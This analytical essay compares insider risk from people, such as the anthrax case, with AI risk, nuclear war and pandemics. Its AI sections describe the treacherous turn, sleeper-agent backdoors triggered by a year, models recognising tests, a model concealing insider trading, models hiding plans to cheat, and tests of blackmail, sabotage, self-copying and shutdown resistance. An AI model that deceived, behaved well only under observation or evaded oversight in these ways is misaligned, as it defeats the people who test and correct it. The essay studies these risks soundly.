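Since the 1960s the US armed forces have run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors review medical and personal records and watch for drug or alcohol abuse, mental illness and erratic behaviour, and colleagues must report problems. Commanders can suspend anyone they doubt. In the 1970s and 1980s they removed thousands of people a year, but nobody knows how many of them would have done harm.

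The military also has a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. It helps even when a dangerous person looks calm, because nobody has to predict what that person will do.

American laboratory staff must pass a security check before working with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the tightest legal controls. The check covers criminal records and terrorist ties, and the FBI receives an automatic alert if police later arrest someone who passed it. Some laboratories also require extensive background investigations, security clearances and medical or psychological evaluations.

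After the FBI's conclusion about the anthrax attacks, the government considered making a full reliability programme compulsory for everyone with access to select agents. Its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, opposed this in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), having found little evidence that such measures could identify people who might become a threat. Very few people failed the existing security check, and NSABB took this to mean that employers were already screening applicants well, but the failure rate would also be low if the check missed most of the dangerous people.

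Dangerous people are hard to identify partly because they are so rare. Suppose that one of 10,000 laboratory workers is planning an attack, and that a psychological test identifies 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag about 500 harmless people and probably the attacker too, so each person flagged would have only about a 1 in 560 chance of being the attacker. An employer would have to investigate or remove hundreds of good workers. Real tests are probably much worse. Martin and Mercer report that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are linked to only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour.

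A check can also go out of date. Most known insiders turn against their organisation after joining it, according to Martin and Mercer. Science Codex's *Securing biological select agents and toxins*, a summary of the National Academies' report, points out that security approval for work with select agents lasted five years, and that a person's life can change a great deal in that time. The report therefore recommended that laboratory staff take part in oversight. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, says reliability measures can reduce the insider threat but can't eliminate it.

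### The missed signs in the anthrax case

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and infecting at least 17 others. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, acted alone. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in his care. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. KUNC (2011) reported that a separate review found the science alone could not prove his guilt.

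If the FBI was right, there had been signs for more than twenty years. CBS News' *Panel* describes a review by nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, who examined his medical records after his death. They found that he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and that it should have kept him from working with anthrax. He left this history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist who had seen a dangerous side of him and signed several waivers that would have let investigators read his records. No investigator interviewed her or read the records.

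More signs appeared shortly before the attacks. His e-mails from that period show him struggling more and more with his mental health, according to the Department of Justice, and he told a co-worker that he had paranoid thoughts and feared losing control of himself. The Army still gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. When FBI agents interviewed him the following March, he knew that his old e-mails mentioned a psychologist and a diagnosis of paranoid personality disorder, according to PBS. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007.

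Other signs came too late to have prevented the attacks. The panel criticised colleagues for failing to report his obvious physical and emotional decline, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but that was in his last months at the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Delving into the suspect's state of mind*, he threatened a therapist and others only after he knew he was a suspect. People did act on those threats, and Lawfare reports that the panel concluded only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting.

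People also reported the wrong man. Early in the investigation, many told the FBI they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. He'd had access to the right strain of anthrax, seemed to know how to spread it by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. By August 2002 the public knew he was under investigation. The FBI later ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept the flask. The antibiotic was also consistent with treatment for an infection he had.

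Ivins's history looks like an obvious warning partly because readers already know whom the FBI blamed. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that none of the panel's members believes a bioterrorist profile exists. The case supports the claim that troubled people show signs, but it is poor evidence that their employers will recognise them in time. It also concerns a deliberate attack, so it is weak evidence about laboratory accidents.

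### Human failures that show no strain

Many laboratory accidents give colleagues no visible warning. Tired or overworked staff make more mistakes, and a supervisor can spot them and send them home, but a careful, well-rested technician can also tear a glove. In 2014, CDC staff sent out live pathogens that they thought were harmless, so they had no reason to look worried. A worker who catches a virus may also pass it on before feeling ill.

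Deliberate wrongdoers can also look normal. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years while working in counterintelligence, where his colleagues' job was to catch spies. Security staff learn what to look for from records, and people who hide their actions well are less likely to appear in them. Martin and Mercer suspect that organisations therefore underestimate insider activity.

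The supposed advantage of people, that they give more warning signs, is therefore small for laboratory accidents. It is larger for nuclear war, where a leader who panics or drinks may alarm those around him, though they would need the authority and time to stop him.

### How an AI could fail without a visible change

The simplest AI failures already come without warning. A language model often gives a false answer as fluently as a true one. Most commercial models sound just as confident when they are uncertain, according to Martin and Mercer, whereas a person who was guessing might hesitate. Martin and Mercer add that people may trust a system too much because it is usually right, and so fail to check the one answer that does serious damage.

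A model can also change after an organisation has tested it. Martin and Mercer mention new data, well-meaning edits to the model's instructions and messages planted by an attacker as possible causes. Testing can't rule out every resulting failure. *Man and Machine* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

#### The treacherous turn

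In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a possibility he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI that was still weak would have a reason to behave well, because its developers might otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It would cooperate until it was strong enough to defeat them, then act against them without warning. Good behaviour from a weak system would therefore not be evidence of good aims, since a system with bad aims would behave the same way.

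The AI need not have planned the change. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful. Once it is powerful enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal never changed, so anyone looking for resentment or deceit in its earlier behaviour would have found none.

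One objection is that a system would have to learn to deceive before it could do so well, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy. This seems to be happening. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list tests in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or interfered with oversight. They caution that models may not behave this way outside artificial tests. Still, these are warning signs that a perfect treacherous turn would not have produced.

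Bostrom expected some early failures of this kind. He worried that developers would correct them, see better behaviour from each new model and conclude that more intelligent systems were safer. If the clumsy deception disappeared, developers would have to work out whether the models had become honest or only better at hiding their deception.

In the "sleeper agent" experiments, which Martin and Mercer cite, researchers deliberately trained language models to behave differently when given a cue. One model wrote secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Further training meant to make the model safe did not remove this behaviour. The experiments show that dangerous behaviour can stay hidden from people who don't know the cue, but not that it arises on its own.

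#### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published a study of this ability, called evaluation awareness. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. This measure would miss any case in which the model recognised a test without writing that it had. They also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test than when they didn't.

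The rise occurred in a single experiment, so it doesn't show that all models are becoming more aware of tests. A model can also recognise a test without planning to exploit it. But the finding does weaken the usual safety evidence, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass regardless of how it behaves the rest of the time.

#### Reasoning and internal states

Developers can often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, but employers can't read a person's thoughts. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, a model playing a stock trader traded on an illegal tip and hid the reason from its manager. The researchers knew this because they could read the model's reasoning, which the manager didn't see.

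But the written reasoning may leave out what drove the model's decision. Martin and Mercer compare this reasoning with the explanations people give for their own choices, which can be sincere and still wrong. Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. In 2026 the company reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. If that continues, people will lose one of their best sources of warning as the systems become more dangerous.

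Models may even have something comparable to stress. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, have found internal patterns that correspond to emotions such as desperation and affect how the model behaves. Strengthening such a pattern can make a model more likely to cheat, sometimes with no emotional language in its output. This supports the claim that an AI under something like strain can look calm from outside, though it doesn't mean that the model feels anything. But researchers found these patterns by measuring activity inside the model, and Savitsky's crew had no comparable way to tell what he was about to do.

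### What people can inspect in a machine

Defenders of AI can argue that machines can provide better evidence than visible stress does. An organisation can log everything a model does and rerun the same situation thousands of times. Martin and Mercer make a similar point when they call language models "endlessly patient" subjects that can take automated tests very quickly. Nobody could have tested Ivins this way in September 2001 to estimate how likely he was to post anthrax.

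By the rule of three, if a model passes 3,000 independent trials of such tests without a failure, its true failure rate in those conditions is probably below about 1 in 1,000. If it recognised a fifth of the trials as tests, discarding them would leave 2,400 and raise the limit only to about 1 in 800. If it recognised nearly all of them, the remaining trials would be too few to put a useful limit on its failure rate in real use.

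Logs can also be read too late. Investigators didn't read the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged before the Hugging Face breach until after it happened. Reading them may help prevent another breach, but it would be no use after a disaster that killed everyone. To stop a failure in progress, someone has to watch in real time, and a large company's agents produce far more text than its staff can read. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check one another. That works best if the models don't share blind spots or help one another hide mistakes.

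Organisations also have to use these methods. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most American rules on insider threats define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI models. Yet the US military has already put models on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its general AI platform. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the conditions where it will work, monitoring it continuously and limiting the damage it can do if both fail. They argue that the lack of such a programme may make AI a greater insider risk than people. Governments could introduce these safeguards, so AI need not remain harder to watch than people.

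### Points at which people could intervene

Some sceptics believe that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need human workers until the economy was fully automated, so societies would pass many milestones before then and could reconsider at each. They add that an AI could cause mass casualties only if it had access to the right weapons or infrastructure, and that people could refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

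Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

Broad and Metz report that companies such as OpenAI can currently shut down systems that go rogue, but that some experts expect future systems to resist. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would be reliable after superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent system could keep copies of itself, make a shutdown ruinously disruptive, earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into facilities.

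All this assumes a system with extraordinary abilities from the start. A less capable one might fail at several of these tasks, and each failure could alert people. The milestones on the way to an automated economy are a weaker safeguard. People could pass them without ever deciding whether to, because each company that replaced its drivers or engineers would be making an ordinary business choice.

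Swoboda and colleagues think the best time to act is before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it, and both could be difficult. New abilities sometimes appear in models unexpectedly, and tools for explaining a model's inner workings can produce convincing but false explanations. Companies also gain from playing down the danger. When an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

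OpenAI's pauses in 2026 make that last piece of evidence less discouraging. But the pauses followed actual intrusions, and a treacherous turn might come without a smaller intrusion first.

People can also see a warning sign and do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares complain of this in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and they describe the response as "a collective shrug". They think one reason is that the signs have come in the least worrying form possible, because the models tried to escape only occasionally, in contrived tests, and may have been playing a role. That is a fair reason for some calm, but a sceptic could explain away nearly every early sign in the same way.

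### Seeing a failure and stopping it

A failure does harm if nobody sees it coming, or if somebody sees it but doesn't stop it. The chance of an uncaught failure is therefore

P(uncaught failure) = P(failure) × (1 − P(seen) × P(stopped if seen))

The figures in this table are invented, and each row covers one person or machine doing the same job for a year.

| Who does the job | Chance of failure | Seen in time | Stopped if seen | Uncaught failure |
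|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1% | 60% | 90% | 0.46% |
| Machine that fails as often | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Machine that fails less often | 1 in 300 | 20% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Fully visible machine | 1% | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |

If the machine fails as often as the person, it is about twice as dangerous because people are worse at catching its failures. The two are equally dangerous when the machine fails about one time in 200, and the machine is safer if it fails less often than that, such as one time in 300.

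Even when all its warning signs are visible, the machine is still slightly more dangerous than the person, because people stop only half the failures they see. Better monitoring can't make up for that. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people dismiss warning signs, a rule requiring companies to shut down a system after certain signs might do more good than a better way of detecting them.

Several opportunities to intervene would help if they were independent. If people had a 20% chance of seeing the problem each time and a 50% chance of then stopping it, each opportunity would have a 10% chance of preventing the harm. Five opportunities would let through 0.9⁵, or 59%, of failures and reduce the machine's rate of uncaught failures from 0.9% to 0.59%. The extra opportunities would not help if the same deception worked every time.

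The risk also depends on the number of machines. If a company replaced one person with ten of the more reliable machines, and they failed independently, the chance of at least one uncaught failure would be about 3% a year. Copies of one model might instead share a flaw and all fail on the same day, which would make failures rarer than if they were independent, but much harder to contain.

Extinction risk is the rate of uncaught failures multiplied by the chance that such a failure kills everyone. Suppose that chance were 1 in 1,000 for a human failure and 1 in 100 for a failure by the more reliable machine. The machine would then pose about six times the person's extinction risk, even though it was less likely to fail uncaught. If the two chances were swapped, the person would pose about fifteen times the machine's risk, despite giving colleagues much clearer warning signs.

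## Where the risks overlap and what a ranking can guide

A person and a machine can also fail together. If an AI system mistakes a meteor for a missile and a president launches a nuclear strike in response, the war that follows is both a nuclear disaster and an AI disaster. Anyone who ranks the two risks separately has to decide which risk the deaths count toward, and that choice can change the ranking.

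### Three ways to count the same deaths

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are close to war. One uses AI to analyse satellite data, and the AI wrongly reports an attack. The president has six minutes to decide, believes the report and orders a launch. The other country retaliates, and a billion people die, most of them in the famine that follows.

One rule goes by the weapon. Nuclear bombs and their smoke killed these people, so all the deaths count as nuclear.

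Another rule assigns deaths to the initiator, meaning whatever set events in motion. Here that was the AI's false report, so all the deaths count against AI. A weakness of this rule is that people can disagree about the initiator, since someone could think the war began with the president's order.

It is also possible to ask what would have happened without AI. People and older computers raise false alarms too, so some crises like this one would have ended in war anyway. Suppose 2% of them would have done so without AI, and 5% do with it. AI's share of the deaths is then

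(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 60%

or 600 million of the billion.

| Rule | Deaths charged to AI | Deaths charged to nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| By weapon | None | 1 billion |
| By initiator | 1 billion | None |
| By what would have happened otherwise | 600 million | 1 billion |

The last row adds up to 1.6 billion because the war could not have happened without nuclear weapons, so all the deaths count against them as well. Both figures are correct, but their sum is not a death toll, because removing either cause would have saved many of the same people. This rule is the most useful for prevention because it measures what a change would have achieved. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the same crisis without AI. If AI prevented more wars than it started, its share would be negative.

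The choice of counting rule matters most for disasters short of extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. If AI would trigger just under a quarter of those nuclear catastrophes, and the 2.13% doesn't already include them, counting catastrophes by what started them would put both risks at about 3.1%.

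If extinction risks were classified by the weapon used, AI would rank much lower, because an AI system would need a weapon to kill everyone. The RAND team judged a pathogen the most plausible weapon, so its scenario would count as a pandemic. The Lancet Commission instead classifies AI-designed biological weapons as an AI risk.

Adding separate estimates can also count the same event twice. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and its biologists gave 1% for engineered pathogens. If half of that 1% involved AI systems releasing pathogens, and the AI experts had already included those cases, the total would be 3.5% rather than 4%.

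### Whether governments would let AI launch

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let an AI launch nuclear weapons by itself. Developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might fool it with false inputs. An American defence law for 2025 calls for people to stay involved in nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

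The political argument is probably stronger than the legal one, because leaders seldom give up their most important powers. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Armies also have less to gain from using AI for nuclear strikes than in ordinary combat, where commanders strike thousands of moving targets. Most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though a government would be unlikely to publicize such a project.

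But the Soviet Union came close to automating a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes its Perimeter system, known as the "dead hand". By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the order to fire. It didn't use AI in the modern sense, and experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

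Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A country that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes of an attack has more reason to trust a machine than one that expects to be able to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples, and notes Russia's interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. The case against handing control to machines is therefore more convincing for the United States than for nuclear-armed countries in general.

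### How AI could make people start a war

AI could make people more likely to order a nuclear launch even if they keep control of the decision. One reason is that it could leave them less time to decide. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and respond, but hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around radar and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Satellites can still detect the heat of the launch, so countries that rely on ground radar would lose the most time. It is unclear how much of this danger is due to AI, since countries might have built such weapons without it.

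AI could shorten the time for decisions in conventional war too. A government that feared losing within hours might adopt a policy of launch on warning, firing its nuclear missiles before the enemy's missiles land. It might also give local commanders advance permission to launch. If AI helped an enemy track its submarines and mobile missile launchers, the government might feel it had to use them before it lost them.

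That kind of tracking faces practical obstacles. A mobile launcher can drive away while a missile is flying toward it, and watching whole oceans would take huge numbers of sensors with better batteries than exist now. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make a government quicker to fire.

Miscalculation is another danger, because people tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its wrong advice even when other reliable instruments contradicted it. Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer in 1983, but a successor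 might trust a better system that had been right for years.

Governments could also misjudge one another's strength, since they can count missiles but have no comparable way to measure the quality of an AI model. Two countries might then go to war, each expecting to win. Convincing fakes could make a crisis worse, and AI Frontiers reports that AI-generated images have already misled leaders of nuclear powers.

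The race to build AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of the US total of 3,700. AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI capability, because many expect whoever is ahead in AI to win everything. A country that thought its rival was about to build a superintelligence might see each advance as an emergency. On this account, AI could contribute to a nuclear war before anyone had built a system capable of escaping control.

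### The King's College war games

In early 2026, newspapers reported that AI models were far more willing than people to start a nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

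On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention, and both models moved at the same time. An accident rule occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

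At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). AI Frontiers describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but most individual decisions were less extreme. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because a model chose it and twice because of the accident rule. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

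GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

The scoring makes the results harder to apply to real leaders. Whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A real president who won that way would still face nuclear winter. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

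No human players took part for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. That finding supports the newspapers' general point better than the 95% figure does.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so his games are better evidence about the advice models might give. A model that seems cautious in ordinary tests might recommend an attack when time is running out, as it usually would be in a real nuclear crisis.

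### More time to decide

AI might also give leaders more time. Chatham House points out that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster than people, so early-warning systems that use it might detect an attack sooner. If AI cut the analysis from five minutes to one, a leader would have four more minutes to look for a mistake.

The same system might raise false alarms, because its developers would have to train it largely on simulations, which might not resemble a real crisis. An early false alarm is less dangerous than a late one only if somebody uses the extra minutes to check it, as Petrov did.

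*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the balance will change as people learn about the technology. At first they may trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their trust may match its reliability. If so, the early years are the most dangerous, but armed forces have used too little AI in nuclear systems for anyone to test the theory.

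AI could also help in calmer times by checking whether countries keep to arms treaties. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that it would be less prone than people to emotion and misjudgement. The results of Payne's games are discouraging. Before one devastating attack, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real one, but still predicted only another threat.

### Help for novices and experts in biology

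The main fear about AI and pathogens is that AI could help someone with little training cause an outbreak deliberately. A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested part of this by having 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

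Those percentages are about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, which might matter if millions of people had access.

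Developers have been more worried about their later models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI uses this level for models that might give novices meaningful help with known threats, and can assign it as a precaution.

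These judgements don't contradict the trial's results. Anthropic was writing about skilled, well-funded groups, who might gain more from AI than a novice who struggles with basic laboratory work. But the companies were judging their own products, and no similar trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared.

This evidence is mainly about attacks. AI might increase laboratory accidents if it encouraged more people to do risky experiments or helped scientists make mirror-image bacteria sooner. AI might also reduce accidents by automating work in which people now make mistakes. AI that helped researchers design vaccines or detect outbreaks sooner would be useful however an outbreak began.

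### How much AI risk comes from other routes

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is about a 12% chance that it will lead to an existential catastrophe. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points of this. The other 6.0 come from scenarios in which people still control the AI, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that the AI makes more likely.

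Metaculus forecasts from May 2023 gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying them gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI. The essay divides this by 65%, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

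The paper then divided the 26% between the two groups based on guesses about how intense competition would be, how quickly AI would improve, whether one system or several would lead, and whether those systems would be misaligned.

| | Loss of control | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Chance of a permanent one | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Share that would be permanent | 63% | 36% |

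The nearly even split depends on the 36%. The authors assumed in every scenario that at least a fifth of catastrophes by other routes would be permanent, because they thought nuclear war and engineered pandemics would be so devastating. The evidence on famine and disease makes that share look high, though it doesn't settle whether survivors would rebuild. If only 5% were permanent, the other routes would contribute about 0.8 points, and most of the existential risk would come from loss of control.

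The essay says its total agrees with a Metaculus figure of 12%, but the essay assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and the Metaculus figure doesn't. With that assumption, the Metaculus forecasts would imply about 18%. The essay also counts mixed cases as loss of control, such as a misaligned AI that damages public debate until a nuclear war breaks out. This is close to counting by initiator, whereas counting by weapon would classify such cases as nuclear war. Its authors acknowledge that they used single guesses without ranges and had little time to test them. The essay gives a good reason to consider both routes, but not to believe that they are equally dangerous.

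### Why the largest risk may not come first

Someone with money to spend needs to know how much danger it would remove, which depends on more than the size of the risk:

risk removed = size of the risk × share of it that the money removes

Suppose AI carries a 3% risk of extinction and nuclear war a 0.5% risk. If 100 million dollars could remove either a thousandth of the AI risk or a hundredth of the nuclear risk, it would lower the total risk by 0.003 percentage points if spent on AI and by 0.005 points if spent on nuclear war. The money should then go toward reducing the nuclear risk, even though the AI risk is six times as large.

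Tractability is how much of a risk further effort can remove. If six policies could halve the risk of nuclear war, as some specialists thought, that risk is unusually tractable. Preventing a loss of control over AI may be harder, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easiest improvements. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace, an extra dollar for that work probably became more valuable. But AI safety may also be underfunded relative to what companies spend on making AI more capable, so neglect alone isn't enough to decide which problem should come first.

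Some remedies reduce several risks at once. If nuclear powers stopped relying on launch on warning, leaders would have more time to catch a false alarm, whether it came from AI or from a radar detecting the Moon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race raises both the risk of war and the risk of losing control, so a deal to slow it could reduce both.

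People disagree about which of these remedies to try first. AI Frontiers prefers limiting hypersonic weapons to pursuing "purely symbolic" bans on AI launching missiles. Chatham House wants every nuclear power to adopt the commitment that Biden and Xi made. If leaders would never delegate a launch to AI anyway, they lose little by promising not to, and the promise might matter most for weaker states that could be tempted to delegate.

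Priority also depends on whose lives count. With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' medians imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 37 million from nuclear war. These are minimums because they assume that every catastrophe short of extinction kills only a tenth of humanity. Someone concerned only with people alive at the time might therefore treat the two risks as about equally serious, but anyone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent would give AI much more weight.

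### Does fear of AI distract from other dangers?

Some AI researchers think that prioritizing extinction by AI is itself harmful. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that governments can pass only so many laws and that scientists have limited time. They fear that a hypothetical superintelligence will draw attention away from surveillance, biased decision-making systems and lost jobs, as well as from nuclear war and pandemics. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that likewise urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

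The case for concern doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad, since a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. Richards and colleagues compare the case to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They are right to reject the reasoning that any chance of an infinitely bad outcome, however small, justifies any sacrifice, but the better objection to the case for concern is that 0.38% may be far too high.

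They also note that the world spends relatively little on preventing an asteroid impact because one is unlikely. That example is a better argument for modest spending than for none. Astronomers have found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and this inexpensive search has greatly reduced uncertainty about one of the few known causes of mass extinction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday stories make the public care less about present problems. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce their concern about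 bias, misinformation, job losses and similar harms, which they still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

In one experiment, the doomsday headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and a larger follow-up found no drop. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

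The experiments weaken the claim that fear of extinction crowds out people's other worries. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and Richards and colleagues are also concerned about laws, research time and money. A parliament that spent a year on superintelligence might still neglect facial recognition, even if its voters worried about both. Testing that would require following budgets and legislation over several years.

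AI Frontiers makes a narrower complaint, that research grants and diplomacy have focused on AI launching nuclear weapons while more likely routes to war get too little attention. Work on either problem aims to prevent the same disaster, so ranking AI against nuclear war doesn't help choose between them.

The two sides also agree on more than their argument suggests. Richards and colleagues want to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command and support research on AI that manipulates people. Either measure would also help against a system that tried to escape human control. In the press release for the 2023 extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for action on misinformation and malicious use as well as on future systems.

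The statement placing AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war doesn't put AI first, so someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger could consistently sign it. It also gives a government with a limited budget no guidance on how much to spend on each risk. Richards and colleagues object to grouping AI with the other two at all.
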